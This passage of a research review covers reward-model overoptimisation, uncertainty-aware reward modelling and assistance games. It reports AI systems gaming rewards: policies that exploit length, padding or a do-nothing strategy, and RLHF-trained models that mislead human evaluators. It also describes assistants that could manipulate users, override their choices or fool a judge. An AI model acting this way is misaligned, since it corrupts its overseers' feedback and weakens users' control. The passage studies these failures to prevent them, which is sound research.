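best-of-N sampling: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

where a and b are constants that differ between reward models. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, for example, best-of-N sampling does best at d = 2, where N is about 150 and the gold score is 1. With N at 22,000 the gold score is down to 0.75, although the learned score is higher than before. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

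Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score declined more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Making the policy five times larger hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked. A KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, though this result may depend on the training settings.

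Ordinary noise can't explain the decline in true reward. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with higher scores then raises the true reward by half as much as the score, on average, so the true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a network may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

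These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now out of date, but the same curve has appeared in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train no separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation in these methods and may have made it worse.

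Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one by treating the true rewards of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the data contain M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of K, its average gain in true reward is at most

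σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many normally distributed values grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. With p at 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data's limit on the gain by about 24%. The extra data also justify a larger KL budget, but only by ln 100, or 4.6.

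In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 labels. For the smallest reward model trained on those labels, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. A curve based on √M explained only 80.3%, but one based on ln M explained 99.0%, too close to the predicted curve for this test to distinguish them. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, and the rule has not yet been tested with human preferences.

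### Noise in the labels and ignorance about the reward

A reward model might predict that evaluators will split 50:50 between two answers because evaluators compared such answers 1,000 times and split evenly. This is noise in the labels, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, and more data won't change the prediction much. The model might also predict an even split because the answers are unlike anything in its data and just happen to get equal scores. In that case there is too little data to determine the reward, which is called epistemic uncertainty.

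The Bradley-Terry formula represents only the noise in the comparisons, not how uncertain the estimated reward gap is. The gap of 1.39 inferred earlier from eight wins in ten has a standard error of 0.79. With 800 wins in 1,000, the gap is the same but the standard error is 0.08. Reward-model training outputs the gap without its standard error.

Training the same reward model several times reveals some of what it does not know. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times for the same task. The 25 resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on answers like those in the training data. At one model size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when each model picked the best of 16 new answers, two models from different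 pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Their disagreement grew further as a policy was trained against one of them.

Reward models can score the same answer differently without disagreeing about which answers are better, because training on comparisons leaves undetermined a constant added to every score for a given prompt. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) show that ten identically configured reward models gave widely varying scores to one answer about who created Superman, but these arbitrary constants could account for part of that variation.

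Eisenstein and colleagues avoid the problem with a small training penalty that keeps the scores in each pair centred on zero. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, train a network to predict the difference between two answers' scores directly, since comparisons do determine that difference.

### A designer who forgot about lava

A full posterior is practical when a reward has only a few parameters. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) compute one from a reward that a designer wrote by hand. A designer chooses a reward with some training setting in mind, so they treat it as evidence of what she wants in that setting:

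P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · true return of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training)

In one example, a robot must cross a map to reach a target. The designer gives values to the grass and dirt on the training maps but doesn't think of lava, which appears on the new maps. A robot that takes her reward literally acts as if there were no penalty for crossing lava.

Suppose a designer could have written a reward that favours dirt or one that favours grass, and that the reward matching her true preference makes the training route worth 2 more. With β at 1 and equal priors, writing the reward for dirt raises the probability that she really prefers dirt to 88%. But her choice is no evidence about lava, because no training route crosses any. If the robot began by giving lava values of −10, 0 and 10 equal probability, it still gives them equal probability after seeing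 her choice.

As with the feeding robot's spoon, maximising the average reward doesn't make the robot careful, because the average value of lava is still 0. Instead, the robot samples rewards from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. In simulations, it crossed lava less often than a robot that took its reward literally.

Such a robot would also avoid harmless new terrain, since it has no evidence about that either. It can avoid lava only if it can tell that lava is new. If its sensors classed lava as dirt, the posterior would give lava the value of dirt with high confidence.

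### Sampling rewards over learned features

Images and text have no short list of features, and nobody can compute the exact posterior over all the weights of a large network. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) offers a compromise called Bayesian REX, which uses a neural network to learn the features and then computes a posterior only over the weights that combine them into a reward. The paper uses this method to learn Atari games from ranked demonstrations, without the game's own score.

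Once the features are frozen, a run of a game reduces to a list of feature totals, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Checking how well new weights explain the rankings therefore takes little arithmetic. The method repeatedly proposes a random change to the weights and accepts or rejects it according to how well the result explains the rankings. It drew 100,000 reward functions from the posterior in about five minutes on a laptop. Policies trained with these posteriors were competitive with or better than those from leading methods that used a point estimate.

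The posterior also revealed a policy that exploited the reward. In the shooting game Beam Rider, a player that did nothing had very long games and a high average return under the sampled rewards. But the 5th percentile of its return was very negative, because its return was very low under some rewards that fitted the rankings. A point estimate might have given this player a high return without showing that risk.

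### Ensembles of reward models

The most common approximation for language models is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. If their scores for an answer disagree, the developer lowers the answer's reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of five members: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

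The experiments used a gold model, as Gao and colleagues had, but some runs also flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree about that much. With best-of-N sampling up to N = 12,500, taking the ensemble's lowest score and penalising variance between its members both prevented overoptimisation, even with flipped labels. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with single reward models when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Plain averaging still overoptimised with noisy labels, because one member that greatly overrates an answer raises the average, and the search can find such answers.

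Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with τ = 0.01 was enough to prevent it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed τ = 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score. The ensembles helped even when the reward models were about as large as the policy.

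Banerjee and colleagues strengthen the KL penalty for answers whose reward scores have higher variance. In a toy problem with three answers, the worst answer had the noisiest score. Ordinary optimisation left the policy worse than its starting point 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for their method. They also trained 80 language-model policies with each method, and the policies trained with theirs varied less in quality. This may be partly because those policies moved less, since any variance above 1 strengthens the penalty. In some of these tests, the variance came from a language model's estimate of how much people would disagree about a text, so it measured noise in human judgements rather than gaps in the reward model's knowledge.

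### Bayesian last layers

An ensemble multiplies the cost of training. A cheaper option is to do what Bayesian REX does and keep a distribution only over the last layer's weights. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, gives the standard formula. If z is the list of features for an answer, the uncertainty in its score is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where H is a matrix that sums up the comparisons. Each comparison adds the feature difference between its two answers, multiplied by itself as an outer product, and the prior adds a constant λ along the diagonal. (The exact version gives less weight to comparisons whose outcome was nearly certain.) Putting the difference between two answers' features in place of z gives the uncertainty in their score gap.

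In the earlier example, the accurate answer is always the longer one, and the features are accuracy and length. The feature difference is then (1, 1) in each of 100 comparisons. With λ at 1, the uncertainty in the gap for another such pair is 0.10. For a short accurate answer against a long inaccurate one, the difference is (1, −1) and the uncertainty is 1.41. The layer therefore gives high uncertainty to the pair that the data can't settle. But if the frozen network had a feature for length and none for accuracy, the uncertainty for this pair would also be 0.10. A Bayesian last layer measures uncertainty about how to weigh the features it has, but doesn't account for missing features.

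*RewardUQ* compares this method with an ensemble of small scoring heads on a shared frozen network, an ensemble that adjusts all the layers, and a method that randomly switches off parts of one network. Each method gives every answer an interval of plausible scores. When the intervals for two answers don't overlap, the method moves up the ranking if its choice is right and down if it is wrong.

The Bayesian last layer performed best in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on one of the three training datasets. The starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods with frozen features did much better when the network had already been trained on millions of preference pairs, whereas most earlier studies had started from general-purpose models. Larger networks brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They didn't train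 any policies, so the ranking doesn't show which method best limits overoptimisation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also found that existing methods performed inconsistently across three preference datasets, although its own method did best on all three.

A Bayesian model can also change which rewards the network tends to learn. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer by a list of non-negative factors and scores it with a weighted sum whose weights are also non-negative. The factors and weights have probability distributions, with priors that push most of them towards zero. On a test whose bad answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.123 for this model, compared with 0.488 for an ordinary reward model.

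They then used this reward to train two language models with 8 billion parameters. The paper reports average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 percentage points over the starting models on eight tests, but averaging its scores for the individual tests gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. A single trivia test, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%, accounts for about two thirds of the 7.5-point gain. In a small blind comparison, two experts preferred one trained model's answers 51% of the time and the starting model's 31%. The method changes the class of rewards and also adds uncertainty, so these results can't show how much the uncertainty helped.

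### How much to subtract for uncertainty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula that connects the rules for combining an ensemble. Let p be the distribution of possible rewards for an answer. Imagine an adversary who can replace p with any other distribution Q, but who pays τ for each unit of KL divergence between them. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

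minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + τ · KL(Q ‖ p)]

Now define Q* as the distribution proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/τ), which gives low rewards more weight than p does. Writing p in terms of Q* turns the expression in brackets into

τ · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − τ · log E[exp(−r/τ)]

where log is the natural logarithm and E is the average under p. Only the KL term depends on Q, and it is zero when Q equals Q*. The cautious reward is therefore

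−τ · log E[exp(−r/τ)]

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−r/τ)] equals exp(−μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²)), and the cautious reward is exactly

μ − σ²/(2τ)

This is the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues tested, with its multiplier fixed at 1/(2τ). The cautious reward approaches the average of the members' scores when τ is very large and the lowest score when τ is close to zero.

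Suppose five reward models score an answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3. The mean is 1, the minimum is −3 and the sample variance is 5. With τ at 5, the adversary raises the weight on the −3 from 20% to 40%, and the cautious reward is about 0.52. The normal formula gives 0.50. The table shows the same scores at other values of τ.

| τ | Exact cautious reward | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
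| 5 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −2.20 | −4.00 |
| 0.1 | −2.84 | −24.00 |

At low values of τ, the normal formula gives a value below every member's score, which no distribution over these five scores could produce. This matters in practice because Coste and colleagues used KL coefficients between 0.01 and 0.2. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, since the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a handful of scores. With five scores, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. For simplicity, they also set the adversary's penalty equal to the KL coefficient, though they acknowledge that the two need not be equal.

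The same paper derives an optimistic reward, τ · log E[exp(r/τ)], by averaging over the uncertainty in a Bayesian model of success. For these five scores and τ = 5, this reward is 1.32, higher than their mean. The designer still has to choose to be cautious, as in the lava example.

### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A system can send uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge instead of lowering their scores. Xu and colleagues trained a network on 6,766 preference pairs to predict which of two answers people prefer, and added a measure of uncertainty that grows with a pair's distance from the training data. They sent pairs with uncertainty above a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it gives a verdict. They chose a measure of what the network hasn't learned, rather than of disagreement among people, because a stronger judge can't remove real disagreement.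 The table gives the percentage of correct choices when just over 40% of the pairs went to the judge.

| Test | No judge | Most uncertain pairs judged | Same number judged at random | All pairs judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| RewardBench, safety questions | 89.4 | 90.0 | 91.6 | 91.1 |
| RM-Bench | 68.0 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 88.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 44.9 | 65.3 | 59.1 | 78.9 |

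Choosing pairs for the judge by uncertainty was clearly better overall than choosing them at random on both tests, and on RM-Bench it took about half as long as sending the judge every pair. On the safety questions, it improved accuracy less than random choice did. The network may have assigned low uncertainty to many of its mistakes there, but chance must also have played some part, because random choice was more accurate than the judge alone.

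The benefit was smaller in policy training. On Arena-Hard, a chat test, the trained policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge and 29.8% when the 18% of pairs with the highest uncertainty went to the judge. Sending the judge about as many randomly chosen pairs gave 28.5%. The judge can also add its own errors, such as the sycophancy bias described earlier. Xu and colleagues suggest that a developer could send the uncertain pairs to people instead.

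### Errors that every member shares

All these methods look for disagreement among candidate rewards or for distance from the training data, so they can't detect a mistake that all the candidates make on familiar-looking answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found such mistakes in ensembles trained on human preferences. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles whose members shared one, and both did better than a single reward model. But assistants trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for overall quality. Combining the members' scores didn't correct these errors because the members made similar ones.

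Suppose each of five ensemble members adds 2 points for padding, so a padded answer with no merit gets 2 from all of them. The variance is zero, so no penalty applies, and the mean, the cautious reward and the minimum are all 2. A good answer gets 3 from four members and 0 from the fifth, for a mean of 2.4, so plain averaging ranks it above the padded answer. With τ at 1, its cautious reward is 1.43 and its minimum is 0, so both cautious rules rank it below the padded answer. Caution can therefore push a policy towards a shared error, because it lowers the scores of other answers but not the score of the answer that every member overrates.

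An explicit likelihood model has the same weakness if all its candidate rewards share a wrong model of the evaluator, such as the earlier one with no term for length. The wrong reward predicts the choices well, so the estimate of β would not be low enough to signal the error. A robot that defers only while it is uncertain would then stop deferring.

Shared errors may also explain why Coste and colleagues reported that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-N sampling, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that they only reduce it. Coste's group added random label errors, which gave the ensemble members no common bias. The same gold model also labelled the data and judged the results, so if it had favoured padding, padded answers would have counted as good. Eisenstein's group used human comparisons and judged the results with larger models, one of which was not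 trained on those comparisons.

The experiments support using caution to delay overoptimisation when the candidate reward models make different mistakes. Correcting a mistake they all share still requires new data or a stronger assumption about the evaluator.

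## Studies of assistants that keep a belief about the user's goal

While working with a user, an assistant that is unsure of her goal can also watch what she does, ask her a question or leave a doubtful step to her. Assistance games describe how an ideal assistant would do this, but Shah doubted that good techniques existed for solving them with very large sets of rewards. Most experiments at the time used small grids with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. More recent assistants handle far more goals, including ones people state in ordinary language.

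### Building a house without seeing the plan

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a simplified version of Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks. The player sees the target house, but the assistant sees only the blocks in place and what the player does. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 locations and ten block types, counting air, which allows more than 10^400 targets. A correct placement or removal earns both the player and the assistant 1 point, and an incorrect one loses them 1. The assistant needs to know little about the target to dig out a foundation the player has outlined, but a lot to add decorations.

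Once the researchers fix a model of how the player behaves, the game becomes a planning problem for a single agent, with some information hidden from it. They first tried PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely if they led to higher reward. PPO easily learned to build a house it could see, but was much less successful at helping with a hidden one. The table shows average results with a simulated player on houses that were not in the training data.

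| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best of many variants | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to use the same noisy reward to learn both how to guess the house and how to act on its guesses. Early in training most guesses are wrong, so the assistant mainly learns that placing and breaking blocks loses points. It then learns to do almost nothing.

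### Guessing the goal, then planning

AssistanceZero separates predicting the player's goal from choosing the assistant's actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess using tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero is given the rules, including how to determine who has won, but the building assistant isn't given what the player will do next or which blocks belong in the house. A neural network predicts both from the game so far. It also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the total future reward.

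Each simulation in the search goes through these steps:

1. Choose an action for the assistant, favouring actions that have scored well so far and actions that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw an action for the player from the network's predictions.
3. Work out the new state of the world, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted houses.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a new situation, then use the network's estimate for the rest of the game and update the values of the earlier actions.

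After many simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search chose most often. If the network gives a location an 80% chance of being stone and a 20% chance of being empty, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If the chances are 40% and 60%, it is worth −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait. The network predicts the house again after each simulated step, so the search can also account for what the assistant would learn from the player's next move.

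The network trained on about 8 million steps of simulated building. Training used the target in each game to reward the network for giving the true blocks a high probability. The best possible prediction under this loss is the posterior, given the training houses and the model of the player. The assistant therefore approximates Bayesian inference without applying Bayes' rule, and, as with any network, its beliefs could be wrong in unfamiliar situations. A version without memory of earlier moves did not help the player.

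The method can also run in real time on a consumer graphics card, with about 20 simulations per move. The trained network did equally well when it chose actions without any search.

### A player model learned partly from data

An assistant that trains with an unrealistic player may fail with real people, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight player models. Two maximised reward, and one of these was approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated recordings of five people playing 18 games, half of them with a human helper. The other three used piKL, which runs a tree search for rewarding actions but starts from an imitation model. The resulting player roughly maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from human play, much like the KL penalty in RLHF.

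| Player model | Error in predicting people who play alone (lower is better) | House completed in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all 18 games | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, all 18 games | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built much faster than people did. The imitation models built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. Only piKL came close to people on both measures.

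The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst, and those trained with piKL did best. This test somewhat favours piKL, because six of the eight test partners had learned from the same recordings.

The winning model is explicit in that it gives a probability for each action a player with a given goal might take. But it isn't Boltzmann-rational, and no short formula describes its errors. It uses an imitation network to capture players' habits and mistakes, and a search to account for their pursuit of the goal. Swamy and colleagues' driving experiment compared structured models with learned ones, whereas this model combines the two approaches.

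### Tests with players, and a missing baseline

The assistant cut the chosen piKL player's actions from 245 to 179 and raised the share of the house completed from 90.0% to 92.6%. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two imitation-based assistants. One was a network that predicted the player's next action without seeing the target, much as a code editor suggests how to finish a line. The other was the same network fine-tuned on the human helper's moves. Each saved the player only four or five actions.

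None of these baselines used an RLHF reward model. The PPO assistants trained on the game's true reward, and the other two learned by imitation. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that in RLHF for chatbots, people compare single replies, whereas it is hard to judge whether a helper should have stepped left or up. More than half of the assistant's actions are such movements. However, Christiano and colleagues had evaluators compare short clips instead of single actions, so someone could try training a reward model on clips of building. The assistance game beat imitation, but the imitation assistant had only nine games of human help to learn from. The experiment did not test how well a learned reward model would do.

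Sixteen people then built the same house five times each. After a practice build, they built it once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human helper, in varying order. Nobody told them which helper they had. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

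Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one game it built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant treated this as evidence about the whole house and broke the others.

### When a question is worth asking

Most people would find it easier to say what they want, but the Minecraft players couldn't talk to their assistant. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes an assistant that keeps a probability distribution over sets of goals written in ordinary language. After each round of conversation, a language model proposes new goals and drops those that now look unlikely or that the assistant has already achieved. The set can therefore grow to include a goal nobody listed in advance.

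*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar belief to decide whether an assistant should ask a question or act at once. Its method, REVOIR, needs no extra training. When a request is ambiguous, a language model lists five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Each score is divided by the total to give a probability, so the scores replace an explicit likelihood. The researchers avoided using the probabilities the model assigns to text because typos and length can affect them.

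The language model also plays the user. For each possible meaning, it predicts how she would answer a given question, and the system updates its belief and drafts a new reply. Another prompt scores how well the reply serves each meaning. The value of asking is then

average reward of the reply after her answer − cost of the question and her answer

and the assistant asks only if this is higher than the value of replying now. In the question-answering tests, the cost depended on how far messages went over a word limit set by the user.

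Suppose someone asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. She could mean the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, or the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. Assume the probabilities are 60% and 40%, and that a correct reply scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Replying "Edmund Gwenn" has an expected score of 0.6. If asking which film she means lowers the final score by 0.1, asking first has an expected score of 0.9, so the assistant should ask.

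If she can correct a wrong reply, and a correction also lowers the value by 0.1, the assistant should instead reply first. Replying at once is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, because 60% of the time she has nothing to correct.

Many earlier methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about the user's meaning. This can waste her time when the possible meanings lead to the same answer. For example, she might mean either the actor in the 1947 film or the actor who won an Academy Award for the role, but the answer is Edmund Gwenn in both cases, so she doesn't need to be asked which she meant.

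### Clarification with simulated users

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with one language model simulating the user and another grading the replies from 0 to 1. They compared it with ReAct, which prompts a model to reason before each action, and with a version of REVOIR that scores questions only by how much they reduce uncertainty. These are the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the same word limits for both versions of REVOIR.

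| Method | Questions when the reply is final | Grade | Questions and corrections when the user can correct | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply without asking | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Reduce uncertainty | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR | 4.0 | 0.544 | 3.1 | 0.562 |

The three methods that asked questions had similar grades. For comparison, a model that paraphrased the reference answer scored only 0.619. REVOIR's main advantage was interrupting the user less when she could correct it. The others asked for more clarification in that case, although they needed it less. REVOIR also used several times as much text as ReAct to reach its decisions.

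With two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR's replies were better than ReAct's. ReAct asked very few questions with these models, and giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason generally made it ask even fewer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat all the methods that asked questions. It did so by listing the answers to several possible meanings, which the grading didn't penalise.

The advantage was clearer in a test of cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences when it had examples of other users, and 49.5% without them. A model fine-tuned to ask useful questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

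In another test, the simulated user was inattentive and 20% of the time gave a reply like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's internal model of the user didn't include this behaviour, but its replies still received the highest grades when the first reply was final. This misspecification is mild, because a dismissive answer contains little information, so the assistant loses little by ignoring it.

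These conversations were with a simulated user, but nine people checked samples of them. They agreed with the simulated user about whether a reply was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. The simulated user was sometimes too strict, since people found 10 of the 18 replies that it rejected to be satisfactory.

### Inferring biases together with the goal

REVOIR doesn't try to learn how a particular user makes mistakes. An earlier system, described in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022), infers a user's biases and reward together while it advises her. It starts with no record of her past behaviour, and she can reject its suggestions.

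Their model of the person has two steps. She first picks an action with probability proportional to

p(a) · exp(β · Q(a))

where Q(a) is the future reward she expects from action a, and p(a) is her tendency to consider it at all. She then switches to the assistant's suggestion with a probability that depends on how much better it looks to her. The second step has its own rationality coefficient, since it is easier to judge a suggestion than to find a good action. Biases change what she expects or considers.

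In one test, simulated people planned a day trip from 100 possible sights. About half had an anchoring bias that stopped them from adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. If someone rejects a museum two kilometres away, she may dislike museums, or she may not consider going that far. Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% probability that she has the bias and a 50% probability that she likes museums, and that an unbiased person rejects the museum 10% of the time if she likes museums and 90% if she doesn't. An assistant that ignores the bias lowers the probability that she likes museums to 10%. One that allows for it lowers the probability only to 37%, and can then suggest a museum nearby.

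Inferring the bias led to better trips than assuming that everyone had it or that nobody did. De Peuter and Kaski also compared their adviser with a system that first asked the person to compare pairs of trips and then planned the whole trip itself. This two-stage design resembles RLHF, although the system inferred the reward with an explicit choice model instead of a neural network. Once the person had taken at least 18 actions, the adviser produced significantly better trips than the two-stage system and the other baselines.

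In a second test, simulated managers who were too optimistic or pessimistic about demand stocked three products. They earned 123.7 points alone and 185.5 with advice. A system that watched them and then took over earned 165.6, and one that was given the true reward and took over earned 187.6.

De Peuter and Kaski attribute little of the adviser's advantage in planning day trips to better inference. They attribute more of it to the person's ability to ignore bad advice, whereas an automated planner's mistakes go straight into the plan. The simulated people behaved according to the same type of model that the assistant used, so the tests don't show what happens when that model is wrong.

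A second version of the assistant could also change the trip directly, and it did even better, partly because it could add sights that biased people would have refused to consider. This helps if the 500-metre limit is a mistake, but it overrides what someone wants if she just dislikes long walks. The modeller assumed that the limit was a bias, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

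### What an efficient learner can guarantee

These experiments don't guarantee good results in other games. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for a repeated game in which the person's preference can change each round. The person sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only her action before responding. The two start with no agreed code, so they have to learn what her actions mean while trying to earn reward.

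The paper compares their total reward with that of the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight. Its algorithms run efficiently and eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that reward. If the best pair averages 0.9 per round, the guaranteed average approaches 0.57. Over T rounds, the total shortfall below the 63% level grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the two agree on a code beforehand. For 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.1 per round without a code and 0.01 with one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

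The 63% limit comes from a known hard problem. If the person has only three possible actions, a fixed strategy gives the assistant at most three different responses. Finding the best strategy then means choosing the three responses that together suit the most of her possible preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in every game unless RP = NP, which would mean that efficient randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems thought to be hard.

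Some games can be much easier to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which the person can reveal her goal with her first action, if she chooses it to be informative and the assistant interprets it that way. The rest of the game can then be solved exactly. Standard methods that infer a goal from behaviour can't distinguish some goals in these games, because the same actions serve those goals equally well.

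The general guarantee requires both the person and the assistant to follow a learning algorithm, and the assistant to see the true reward after each round. If the assistant saw the person's rating instead, it could learn to make its work look good, as in the installation examples of Lang and colleagues.

The preferences must also be independent of what happens in the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, then in some games no learning algorithm can match the best fixed pair. If the person has two possible actions, the shortfall can be at least one sixth of a point per round, however long they play. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant that changes what people want.

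### Manipulation remains untested

None of these experiments tested whether an assistant would manipulate the person it was helping. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the reward depends on the person's goal rather than her feedback. This is hard to check in their own game, because the player can see the blocks and compare them with the target.

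The argument also depends on specifying the shared reward correctly. The most successful PPO variant earned points only for the blocks it placed, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could give an assistant an incentive to stop the player from acting so that it can place the blocks itself.

For chat assistants, they suggest using a language model to judge whether the assistant completed the user's task, or running tests that the user can't see. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the user, but it could still fool the judge, for example by exploiting the sycophancy bias described earlier.

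An assistant that shares the person's correct reward can still act in ways that look like manipulation. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues study games in which neither player sees everything. They prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the person can observe, even when the person plays optimally and the assistant has otherwise equivalent actions that wouldn't interfere.

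A better model of the user could also make manipulation easier. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant that models a user's biases very accurately could exploit them to weaken the user's control.

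## Evidence from paid evaluators and systems in public use

Researchers can test whether training on approval misleads people by using tasks with known answers and checking whether the answers evaluators approve are correct. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, but OpenAI has described two cases in which a reward changed ChatGPT's behaviour in ways the company hadn't intended. Explicit likelihood models are also in public use, on leaderboards that rank chatbots by votes and adjust for the length and formatting of their answers.

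### Judgements before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people to judge a language model's work before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. A typical passage was about 5,000 tokens, so they would have had to read more than 1,000 words a minute to finish it in that time. In the other task, the model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them which version of the model they were judging.

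The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on whether a program passed its two easiest tests. This rule correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 compared with 0.63).

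| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
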